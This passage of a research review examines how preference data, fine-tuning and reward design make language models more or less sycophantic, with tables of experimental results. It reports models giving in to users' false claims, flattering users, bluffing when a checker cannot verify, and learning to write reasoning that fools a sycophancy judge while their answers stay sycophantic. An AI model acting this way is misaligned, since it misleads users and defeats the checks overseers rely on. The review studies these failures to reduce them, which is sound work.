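SFT on only the preferred responses raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. This fits the explanation based on the difference between teachers, since SFT never shows the student the rejected responses. However, the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two methods used different learning rates. The preferred responses still had some effect without the rejected ones, which supports the concern that SFT can pass on a teacher's habits.

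### Why filtering did not work

Blank and colleagues searched Olmo 3's preference data for pairs that teach a model to capitulate and found almost no candidates, so a developer would have little to delete. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with several turns. A user corrected the assistant on a factual point in just 11 examples, and none of these rewarded giving in to a false claim.

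In general, the preferred responses also agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, found agreement in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues use these pairs to predict whether a reward will favour agreement. Their theory, applied prompt by prompt, would predict less agreement with false claims after training. But capitulation rose, so checking preference data for a bias towards agreement can miss a large effect on how a model responds to objections.

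The researchers then tried two automatic methods:

- The first method compared the model's internal activations before and after DPO while it answered the test questions, then looked for training pairs that pushed the activations in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs had little effect. In earlier work by others, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.
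- The second method looked for pairs whose preferred response became relatively more likely when a system prompt told the model to yield to social pressure. With Olmo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised capitulation no more than 25,000 random pairs did.

The amount of data helps explain why the first filter failed. Blank and colleagues trained students on random samples of the delta-learning pairs.

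| Delta-learning pairs used | Capitulation |
|---|---|
| 0 (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| About 125,000 | 38.1% |

Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had come from the delta-learning half, about 65,000 pairs from that half would have remained, along with the GPT-judged ones. The remaining pairs are enough to produce most of the increase unless the deleted pairs were much more influential than average.

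Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. If every pair shifts the model slightly in the same direction, no single response has to look sycophantic, and the remaining pairs still have an effect when some are removed. The random samples do not prove this, because a few thousand influential pairs scattered through the data would produce a similar rise. But both search methods failed to find such a group, which a thinly spread signal would explain.

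If Blank and colleagues are right, developers should change how they produce the preference pairs. The researchers suggest choosing teacher models with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. With the judged pairs, sycophancy still increased in Olmo 3, but by less, possibly because judges tend to choose responses from larger models, which also tend to give in more.

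### Adding pairs that discourage sycophancy

Developers can also add preference pairs that target sycophancy directly. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B with DPO to reduce particular kinds of social sycophancy. The preferred response affirmed the user if and only if people answering the same question had done so, so the model could not succeed by always being critical.

Retraining worked well for reducing emotional validation. On advice questions, the original model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, and the retrained one did so 12 points less often than people. Retraining worked poorly for questionable assumptions, such as a user's unsupported belief that their partner doesn't care about them. The original model accepted 82% of these, and the version trained to challenge them accepted 85%. The version trained against emotional validation accepted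 only 61%.

The experiment did not include a model trained with DPO on randomly labelled pairs, so further training alone could have caused some of the changes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes this control in a related experiment. One copy of each model learned from 1,000 pairs designed to reduce sycophancy, while another learned from the same prompts with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled.

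### Whether people reward agreement more on their own prompts

In author-coupled labelling, people judge responses to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture about it on the possibility that judges favour answers they already believe. Someone who believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis may prefer a response that agrees because it seems correct to them. An independent judge is less likely to share the mistake. But if judges favour agreement mainly because it seems kind or supportive, using an independent judge may make less difference.

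No direct test of the conjecture appears to have been published. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, yet they still sometimes chose the sycophantic answer. Using independent judges therefore does not eliminate the problem. The experiment cannot show whether it reduces the problem, because there was no comparison group of people judging answers to their own prompts.

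Existing datasets give conflicting hints about the effect of having people judge responses to their own prompts, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the agreement gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But on false claims from users who seemed open to disagreement, the gap was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions to judges, so neither comparison isolates the effect of judging one's own prompts.

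To test the conjecture properly, researchers could ask people to write prompts about things they believe, then have both the writers and strangers judge the same responses. They could train one reward model on each set of judgments and use each reward model to train a copy of the same assistant. If the conjecture is right, the assistant trained on the writers' judgments would agree with false claims more often.

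### How far the results extend

Blank and colleagues' experiments show that preference data can greatly change how often a model capitulates. When they trained the same Olmo 3 checkpoint on the same prompts but varied the pair of teachers, the capitulation rate ranged from 0.2% to 38.1%. No person judged the delta-learning pairs, so such an effect does not require human approval. The experiments therefore do not show how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy in other assistants.

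All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and both recipes came from the Allen Institute. Larger models may be less likely to change their answers under pressure, or may learn something different from the same pairs. The reported margins of error account for the sampling of test responses but not for chance differences between training runs, so small gaps between students are less certain than the effect of reversing the labels.

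In the multiple-choice test, the model could also give little more than an answer letter after the objection. In an ordinary conversation, it could check its reasoning, explain why it disagrees or ask what the user has in mind. Nobody has yet shown that changing the teachers affects these longer replies as much.

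## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model capitulate more even when it uses only preferred responses, as it did with Olmo 3. Some researchers have written fine-tuning examples to teach models to resist social pressure. Others have found that examples written for unrelated purposes can weaken that resistance.

### Making the user's opinion uninformative

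Most of Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user gave no opinion. They usually accepted the same sums when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tried to remove this habit with a short extra round of SFT. They built each training example in four steps:

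1. Take a labelled item from one of 17 public language datasets, such as the sentence "this movie is great" with the label "positive sentiment".
2. Turn it into a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) or a false one (it is not).
3. Invent a user with a name, an age and a university post who agrees or disagrees with the claim.
4. Ask the model whether it agrees, and take the correct answer from the dataset's label.

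Across the examples, the user's opinion says nothing about the truth:

P(claim is true | user agrees) = P(claim is true | user disagrees)

If there are two options and users agree at random, a model that copies the users does no better than guessing. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, however, copying suggestions often earned the reward, so models learned to follow them.

This training only works if the model can tell which claims are true. Otherwise, it can't tell why the correct answer sometimes matches the user's opinion and sometimes doesn't, and it may learn to answer at random. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the user's opinion from 100,000 examples, asked each model about the claims alone, and deleted the examples it got wrong. They tested this filter by training with and without it. The 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the sums with the filter and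 erratic without it.

After training, the models matched the user's view 4.7 to 10.0% less often on opinion questions with no correct answer. The reduction was 8.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model, where instruction tuning had caused a 26.0% increase. The three larger models also rejected nearly all the false sums when the user endorsed them. The smallest model began to accept all of them, possibly because it had passed the filter by guessing.

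The training data contained no arithmetic and no opinion questions, so the effect carried over to new subjects. It is less clear whether it carried over to new wordings, because the tests used the same prompt format as the training data, in which a user introduces themselves and states a view. Every test was a single message with two or more options. All the sums were false, so a model that disagreed with every claim would have scored perfectly on them.

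### Matching the model's own answer

Wei and colleagues needed labels to know which claims were true. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to a neutral question as the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both start from a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5, (B) 4", and a wrapped prompt, which adds that the user likes answer A.

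In the text version, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model first answers the clean prompt. The developer then fine-tunes the model to give that same response, *y*, to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

text loss = −log π(*y* | wrapped prompt)

The activation version uses no responses. It trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those that the original model had on the clean one:

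activation loss = average of ‖**h**(wrapped) − **h**₀(clean)‖²

Here **h** is the activation in the model being trained and **h**₀ is the activation in the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the text that both prompts end with, which in the example is the question and its options. Training on every position had made the model behave erratically.

A preliminary test supported matching activations. When Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read a wrapped prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

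The training questions came from ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with its visible reasoning turned off. They then added a wrong suggestion to MMLU questions and tested the models on them. The table shows how often each model chose the suggested answer.

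| Chose the user's wrong answer (%) | Untrained | Text version | Activation version | DPO | Older model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 27.0 | 18.6 |

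The next table gives accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Text version | Activation version | DPO | Older model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 66.4 |

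The text version reduced yielding in all five models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and hardly changed accuracy. The activation version did about as well on the Gemma models, but its effect on Gemini was within the margin of error.

For DPO, Irpan and colleagues used the model's response to the clean prompt as preferred and its response to the wrapped prompt as rejected. This worked better than any other method on the smallest model but nearly doubled yielding in Gemini. They do not explain the difference. Gemini may have yielded so rarely before training that most pairs contained two responses with the same answer, in which case DPO would have learned from incidental differences between them.

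The last column shows an ablation in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, wrote the target responses. Gemini's accuracy fell by 24 points, and it chose the user's wrong answer 4.6 points more often. The drop in accuracy may fully explain the second change. If a model's errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, a 24-point drop would make it pick the suggested option about 8 points more often. So the older model's responses clearly damaged Gemini's knowledge, but they may not have made it more willing to side with users.

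Training on the model's own responses doesn't guarantee that it keeps its abilities. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared responses collected once before training, as in the text version above, with responses the model writes afresh at every step. In their method, the model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original, which sees only the clean prompt, scores each token:

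gap = log π(token | wrapped prompt, text so far) − log π₀(token | clean prompt, text so far)

Training reduces the average gap, which makes the model less likely to write text to which the frozen copy assigns low probability. Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with fixed responses and to 8.1% with fresh ones. For one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, training on fixed responses lowered scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 points, while training on fresh ones lowered them by no more than about 7.

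Han and colleagues also subtracted how often each model picked the same wrong answer without the suggestion, which removes most errors due to ignorance. By this measure, fresh responses eliminated 76 to 85% of the yielding, and fixed responses eliminated 36 to 72%. The test questions were new but had the same multiple-choice format as the training questions.

### Where the suggestion appears

Irpan and colleagues tested their models on new questions but did not test new kinds of pressure. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) retested both of Irpan and colleagues' versions of consistency training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with a version that matches the model's attention patterns and one that uses reinforcement learning. All four versions used the same 1,213 training questions, with the user's suggestion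 always placed before the question. The main measure was how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer that the model got right without it.

Every method reduced this rate for the kind of suggestion used in training. The effect was weaker for five other kinds of misleading cue, including a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. On Llama, the text version barely changed how often the model followed these other cues.

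The position of a suggestion mattered more than whether its wording was new. Training protected the models about as well against new phrasings as against familiar ones when the suggestion came before the answer options, but the protection weakened when it came after them. To rule out that later suggestions are just stronger, Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions that had swayed Llama about equally often before training. The activation version removed 82% of the yielding to suggestions placed before the options but only 17% for those placed after. When the suggestion came at the very end of the prompt, the text version made Llama yield more than it had before training.

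This is a bad sign for conversations, where an objection always comes after the question and the model's answer. Yao and colleagues had already found that assistants follow "I think the answer is B" far more often when it comes as a reply than when it comes before the question. Varying the suggestion's position during training extended the text version's protection to the end of the prompt in both models, but in Llama it halved the protection when the suggestion came first.

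Some of the improvement can come from training on the target answers themselves rather than from learning to ignore the user. Gupta and colleagues ran a control that used the same target answers without the suggestions. On Gemma, the control reduced yielding to the trained kind of suggestion two-thirds as much as the text version did, but on Llama it increased yielding. Irpan and colleagues had no such control, so some of the benefit they measured may also come from extra practice at multiple-choice questions.

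The training also seems to weaken the mechanism behind yielding without removing it. In both models, a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text, carries the suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60 to 91% of the errors that remained after consistency training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. (Correct suggestions also lost about as much influence as wrong ones.)

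An experiment with longer conversations gives little reason to expect that resistance to one kind of pressure will carry over to others by itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. On multiple-choice sycophancy tests that were not part of the training, ordinary instruction tuning did better than the text version of consistency training. On a test in the style of Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, every method made the model slightly more sycophantic. Learning not to sound frustrated is evidently different from learning to keep an answer.

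Consistency training also depends on the starting model behaving well when it isn't under social pressure. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Africa and Mani in which this training made already sycophantic models worse. None of these experiments shows that a trained model will defend a correct answer in its own words over several turns.

### Learning to sound warm

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's resistance to social pressure even when the data look harmless. After 125 more training steps on ordinary instruction data, every model in Gupta and colleagues' experiment followed suggestions more often, including the original models that had never received consistency training.

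In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language but the same facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten responses.

The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Unlike in the consistency experiments, the models answered in free text, and a judge model marked the answers. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark.

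Most of the loss of accuracy therefore occurred even when the user stated no belief. The part specific to yielding is the extra damage that a false belief does to a warm model:

(warm − original errors, with belief) − (warm − original errors, without belief)

The difference is about 4 points (11 − 7). Warmth training made models give more wrong answers even without pressure from users, and it also made them give way to users more often.

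The warm models' scores on MMLU and school maths problems stayed about the same, so they had not simply lost knowledge. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0.

The most informative control used the same conversations, with responses rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Three models were trained on these responses, and their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The conversations and fine-tuning itself therefore can't explain the warm models' extra errors, which must come from how GPT-4o rewrote the responses. Warmth is the obvious difference, but the rewriting could also have softened corrections or made statements vaguer. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 rewritten messages by hand.

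If training on friendly text makes models give in more, the datasets of cheerful maths problems that activated Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction could be contributing to sycophancy after all.

The warmth effect appears in open-ended answers and extends to subjects the training did not target. However, each test prompt was a single message that stated the user's belief in a fixed template. The tests therefore measure deference to that belief, but not how a warm model responds to a later objection, which could be better or worse.

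### Learning to doubt itself

Character training often uses first-person examples of how the intended character talks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote the reactions from the point of view of someone who holds one of six beliefs about themselves, in three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. The examples contained no factual questions.

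One test measured how often a model changed its answer after pushback. Each figure below is the rate for the model trained on the negative belief minus the rate for the model trained on its positive counterpart, in percentage points. The three Llama columns show results from the same training with different random seeds.

| Pair of beliefs | Llama 3.1 8B, seed 42 | Llama, seed 7 | Llama, seed 123 | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
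|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless − worthy | 19.3 | 21.1 | 22.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Unlovable − lovable | 29.3 | 36.8 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Incapable − capable | 37.3 | 11.3 | 47.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

A few hundred sentences unrelated to facts or arguments greatly changed how often Llama capitulated, but had almost no effect on the other two models. The differences alone don't explain why, because the capitulation rate can't shift much in a model that nearly always or nearly never changes its answer.

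These figures also do not compare trained models with the original, so a gap of 19 points could mean that negative reactions made Llama capitulate more, that positive ones made it capitulate less, or both. For the pair "incapable" and "capable", changing only the seed moved the gap from 11 to 47 points. Such large variation between seeds is a reason for caution about other experiments that rely on one training run.

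Training models on negative beliefs made them less willing to state what they knew (capitulation), but had no consistent effect on whether they conformed to a user's wrong answer (deference). Even when both models in a pair knew the answer, the one trained to feel incapable was more likely to say "I don't know" than its capable counterpart, by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.6.

Wu and colleagues measured all of this by comparing the probabilities of prepared replies, so the models never wrote their own responses to the pushback.

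## Experiments that change the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can keep the prompts the same and change only what earns a high score. The simplest change is to subtract points for agreeing with a false claim.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues calculate how large this penalty has to be. On prompts that contain a false claim, they replace the reward *r* with

corrected reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*A*(*x*, *y*)

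Here *A* is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and λ is the number of points deducted. The penalty multiplies *m*₁, the average weight exp(β*r*) of agreeing responses, by exp(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting rate when this reduced weight equals *m*₀, the average weight of corrections. Solving for λ gives the smallest penalty that prevents an increase:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(*m*₁/*m*₀))

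In the worked example with a reward of 1 for agreement, 0 for correction and β = 1, *m*₁ is *e* and *m*₀ is 1, so λ is 1. With this deduction, the assistant agrees 30% of the time after training, which is its starting rate, instead of 54%. A developer has to deduct more to push agreement below that rate. With λ = 2, agreement falls to 14%.

Average scores are a poor guide to the size of the penalty. In the earlier example with a few blatantly agreeing responses, training at β = 1 made agreement more common even though it scored slightly lower than correction on average. The formula gives a penalty of 0.30, while a developer who compared averages would deduct nothing.

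Every agreeing response loses the same number of points, so clear responses still earn a higher reward than muddled ones, both among responses that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. The average can stay steady even when agreement changes a lot on individual prompts. Suppose an assistant initially agrees 30% of the time on each of two prompts, and agreement scores 1 point higher than correction on the first and 1 point lower on the second. At β = 1, a shared penalty of about 0.21 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

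Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a reward model's activations for about 400 labelled responses. The probe gives each response a sycophancy score *S*, which they subtracted from the reward:

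new reward = *R* − λ*S*

A probe trained only on opinion questions would have penalised all agreement, so the training data also included factual questions on which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

Papadatos and Freedman used the new reward for best-of-*N* selection. An assistant wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems after the user had expressed an opinion of the poem, and GPT-4 judged how much that opinion affected the tone of the selected comments. As *N* increased, the effect grew with the original reward model, UltraRM, but shrank when the penalty was added. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the effect even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

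The original reward provides a matched control, because the same assistant wrote the comments in both conditions. The test also used a judge other than the probe. But Papadatos and Freedman only selected among responses and didn't train the assistant, and commenting on a poem doesn't involve a correct answer that the assistant could abandon. They also trained the probe partly on comments about other poems, so the test was close to the probe's training data.

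### When the detector makes mistakes

A penalty on agreement needs a detector, and training can exploit the detector's errors. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, and the penalty is large enough to eliminate those it catches. With the rewards from the worked example, an assistant that starts at 30% agreement ends at 10% after training at β = 1. At β = 5, it ends at 86%, because training makes the missed responses far more common. Without the penalty, it would have reached 98% at the same β, so a detector that catches 90% of agreeing responses achieves little under strong optimisation.

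Shapira and colleagues expect detectors to have the most trouble when the user only implies a view, because neutral wording is then hard to tell from mild endorsement.

Hadida and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using a penalty from a judge model that looked for sycophancy in the models' written reasoning. The models learned to write reasoning that the judge accepted, but their final answers remained sycophantic.

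### Splitting the reward into parts

A single score can also hide whether a model gave in to the user or ignored the evidence in the prompt. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues describe a reward with separate terms for these failures and test it on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The dataset contains 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two opposing pieces of evidence. The user asserts the same opinion throughout a group, with one of three levels of claimed authority. Combining each level with each piece of evidence gives six prompts, and the evidence supports the user in three and contradicts the user in the other three. The model also answers the question with each piece of evidence and no pressure, and these two answers serve as reference points.

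A small classifier then estimates whether a new response entails or contradicts a reference answer. The reward combines five terms:

| Term | What raises or lowers the reward |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | More for not contradicting the unpressured answer to the same evidence |
| Context fidelity | More for entailing that answer |
| Position consistency | More for taking the side of the evidence when it contradicts the user |
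| Agreement penalty | Less for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | More for entailing the unpressured answer, in mathematics and physics only |

The factual term has the same formula as the context fidelity term, so it just gives context fidelity more weight. The factual term also compares the response with the model's earlier answer rather than an independent solution. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, which conflicts with the other terms.

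The researchers first trained the model with SFT on the unpressured answers, then with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In an early attempt, the model's replies became short and hedging, averaging fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. The researchers added the SFT stage and a stronger constraint to stay close to the starting model to prevent this.

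Another experiment repeated the training of Llama 3.1 8B with one component removed at a time. In the table, a good model scores low in the first and last columns and high in the middle two.

| Version | Shift under pressure | Match with unpressured answer | Difference between opposing evidence | Hedging and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0.000 |
| No pressure resistance | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
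| No context fidelity | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| No position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | 0.243 | 0.000 |
| No agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | 0.287 |
| No factual correctness | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
| No SFT stage | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.093 |

Removing a term from the reward mainly worsened the measure most similar to that term. The comparisons are matched, but the measures use the same classifier as the reward and similar formulas, so the results mostly confirm that the model learned what it was rewarded for.

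The full training did not make Llama 3.1 steadier on factual questions. Its shift under pressure was 0.030 before training, 0.143 after SFT and 0.031 at the end. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have reversed the increase from SFT, although the paper's text describes SFT's effect on this measure as a modest improvement.

Some of the results also look unreliable. The trained Llama model has identical scores, to four decimal places, on factual and opinion questions. The paper reports −0.78 for a measure that can only lie between 0 and 1.

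SycophancyEval is a more independent test because its questions and forms of pressure differ from those in training. The rate of following a user's wrong suggestion fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The rate of giving in to "Are you sure?" fell by at most 4 points, but it started at only 0 to 6%. Yao and colleagues found much higher rates in similar assistants, so this version of the test may have put little pressure on the models. On ELEPHANT, the trained models were no better at challenging a user's framing of a problem.

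No run used the same prompts with an ordinary single reward, so the gains on SycophancyEval may come from SFT, or from any reinforcement learning on these prompts, rather than from splitting the reward.

### Rewarding correct answers

In RLVR, agreeing with the user earns no reward by itself, but the evidence from finished models is mixed on whether this reduces yielding. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during RLVR on both SycEval and the opinion questions, while Tülu 3 changed little. Hong and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Yao and colleagues, compared 17 models and found that those optimised for reasoning were more resistant to repeated pressure. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward.

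Reply length is a possible confound, because models trained to reason usually write more before they answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters by having a user challenge their answers without giving a reason. When the models had too little space to finish reasoning, the ones that kept correct answers also tended to keep wrong ones. With more space, these tendencies no longer went together, and in most settings the models corrected more errors than they introduced. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) also reports that correct answers replaced deference at the maximum reasoning setting. Some of a reasoning model's resistance to pressure may therefore come from the extra writing, which a developer can allow without changing the reward.

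In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested a correctness reward directly. They trained SmolLM3 3B with GRPO on 800 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached. They asked the model 100 new questions with and without the opinion and counted how often its answer changed. Before training, the answer changed on 23% of questions.

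They compared the correctness reward with one that needs no answer key, based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for encouraging honest answers in surveys. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and each includes an answer and a guess at the percentage of people who would say "true". The first part of the reward is

surprise score = ln(actual share of this answer / predicted share)

If 40 of the 64 responses say "false" when the average prediction was that 50% would, each of those 40 scores ln(0.625/0.5), or about 0.22. The other 24 each score about −0.29. The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. If all 64 responses repeat the user's opinion and predict that all of them will, they all score zero.

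| Training | Answers changed by the user's opinion (points) | Accuracy with the opinion present (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | −18 | +17 |
| Truth Serum, both parts | −19 | +13 |
| Surprise score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| SFT on synthetic opinions | −23 | +22 |

Yielding clearly fell after training with the correctness reward, but the fourth row makes it hard to say why. The prediction score does not directly reward any particular answer, yet training on it alone achieved about three-quarters of the same reduction. Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain this, but suggest that responses with the majority answer may also contain better predictions, which would reward that answer indirectly. Practice with the questions and their format could also have helped, and a run with random rewards would have tested this.

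The last row shows a version of Wei and colleagues' synthetic-data method. It reduced yielding at least as much as the correctness reward did and used about a sixtieth of the computation. On such simple questions, reinforcement learning had no visible advantage over training on good examples.

The researchers trained each version only once, and they trained and tested all of them on the same kind of question. With 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little. The correctness reward also helped in a separate run on five-turn conversations, delaying the model's first change of position by an average of 0.67 turns. The researchers did not try this reward on other base models. They tried the Truth Serum reward on four others, and for three of them it hardly changed how often a user's opinion swayed the model.

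Rewarding correct answers can also train a model to follow the user, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Developers therefore need prompts in which following the user often leads to a wrong answer.

### What the checker leaves out

Training never rewards a model for questioning a problem if every training problem has an answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics, rewarding them for correct answers. Afterwards, the models almost never said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, even though the prompt allowed it.

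The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or adding an impossible condition. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward.

| Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Altered competition problems | 0% | 75% |
| Unanswerable word problems | 0% | 79% |
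| Unanswerable factual questions | 1% | 70% |

The models were trained on mathematics and also tested on factual questions, with ordinary training as a matched control. The two larger Qwen models improved as much as Llama, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed on the mathematics. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by up to 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues did not include users who push for an answer, but some of their altered problems resemble questions with a false premise. Their results suggest that rewarding only answers can teach a model to accept whatever a question assumes.

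A checker may also be able to confirm one verdict but not its opposite. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give the example of a model that has to judge whether a program is correct. It can prove that the program has a bug by finding an input on which it fails, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. Suppose the model earns *b* for saying "correct", without proof, and *r* for a valid demonstration of a bug. If its demonstrations succeed with probability *p*, honesty about faulty programs pays better when

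*p* · *r* / *b* > 1

One of their code models began with *p* = 0.735, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unproven "correct".

Across seven setups, no run that began above this threshold ended with the model habitually bluffing. The checker also helped slightly below it. On logic puzzles with the ratio at 0.95, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same expected reward at the start. All four models trained with the checker recovered from an early drop in honesty, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. The checker rewarded better proofs, so the models improved at finding them. But a very generous reward for finding bugs, at a ratio of 3, led two code models to call about half of all correct programs faulty.

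No user expressed an opinion in these experiments, but an assistant could face a similar imbalance if it were easily rewarded for agreeing with a user and had to prove its case to be rewarded for disagreeing. On one set of puzzles, a probe fitted before the training could still recover the right verdict from the activations of models that had learned to bluff, so the training had changed their answers without erasing that information.

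## Experiments with written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles for how their models should treat users, and both want less sycophantic models. A written principle works only through training data or a reward, so an experiment on one always tests the wording together with the training method.

### Honesty in the published texts

Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". One reason the constitution gives for honesty is that "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted in the blog post *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). It also says that "Claude should not even tell white lies" and that "sometimes being honest requires courage" (quoted in the post *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*). The constitution also covers sycophancy, according to Axios'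 *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios that Claude may say something hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh, because this is a way of caring for the person.

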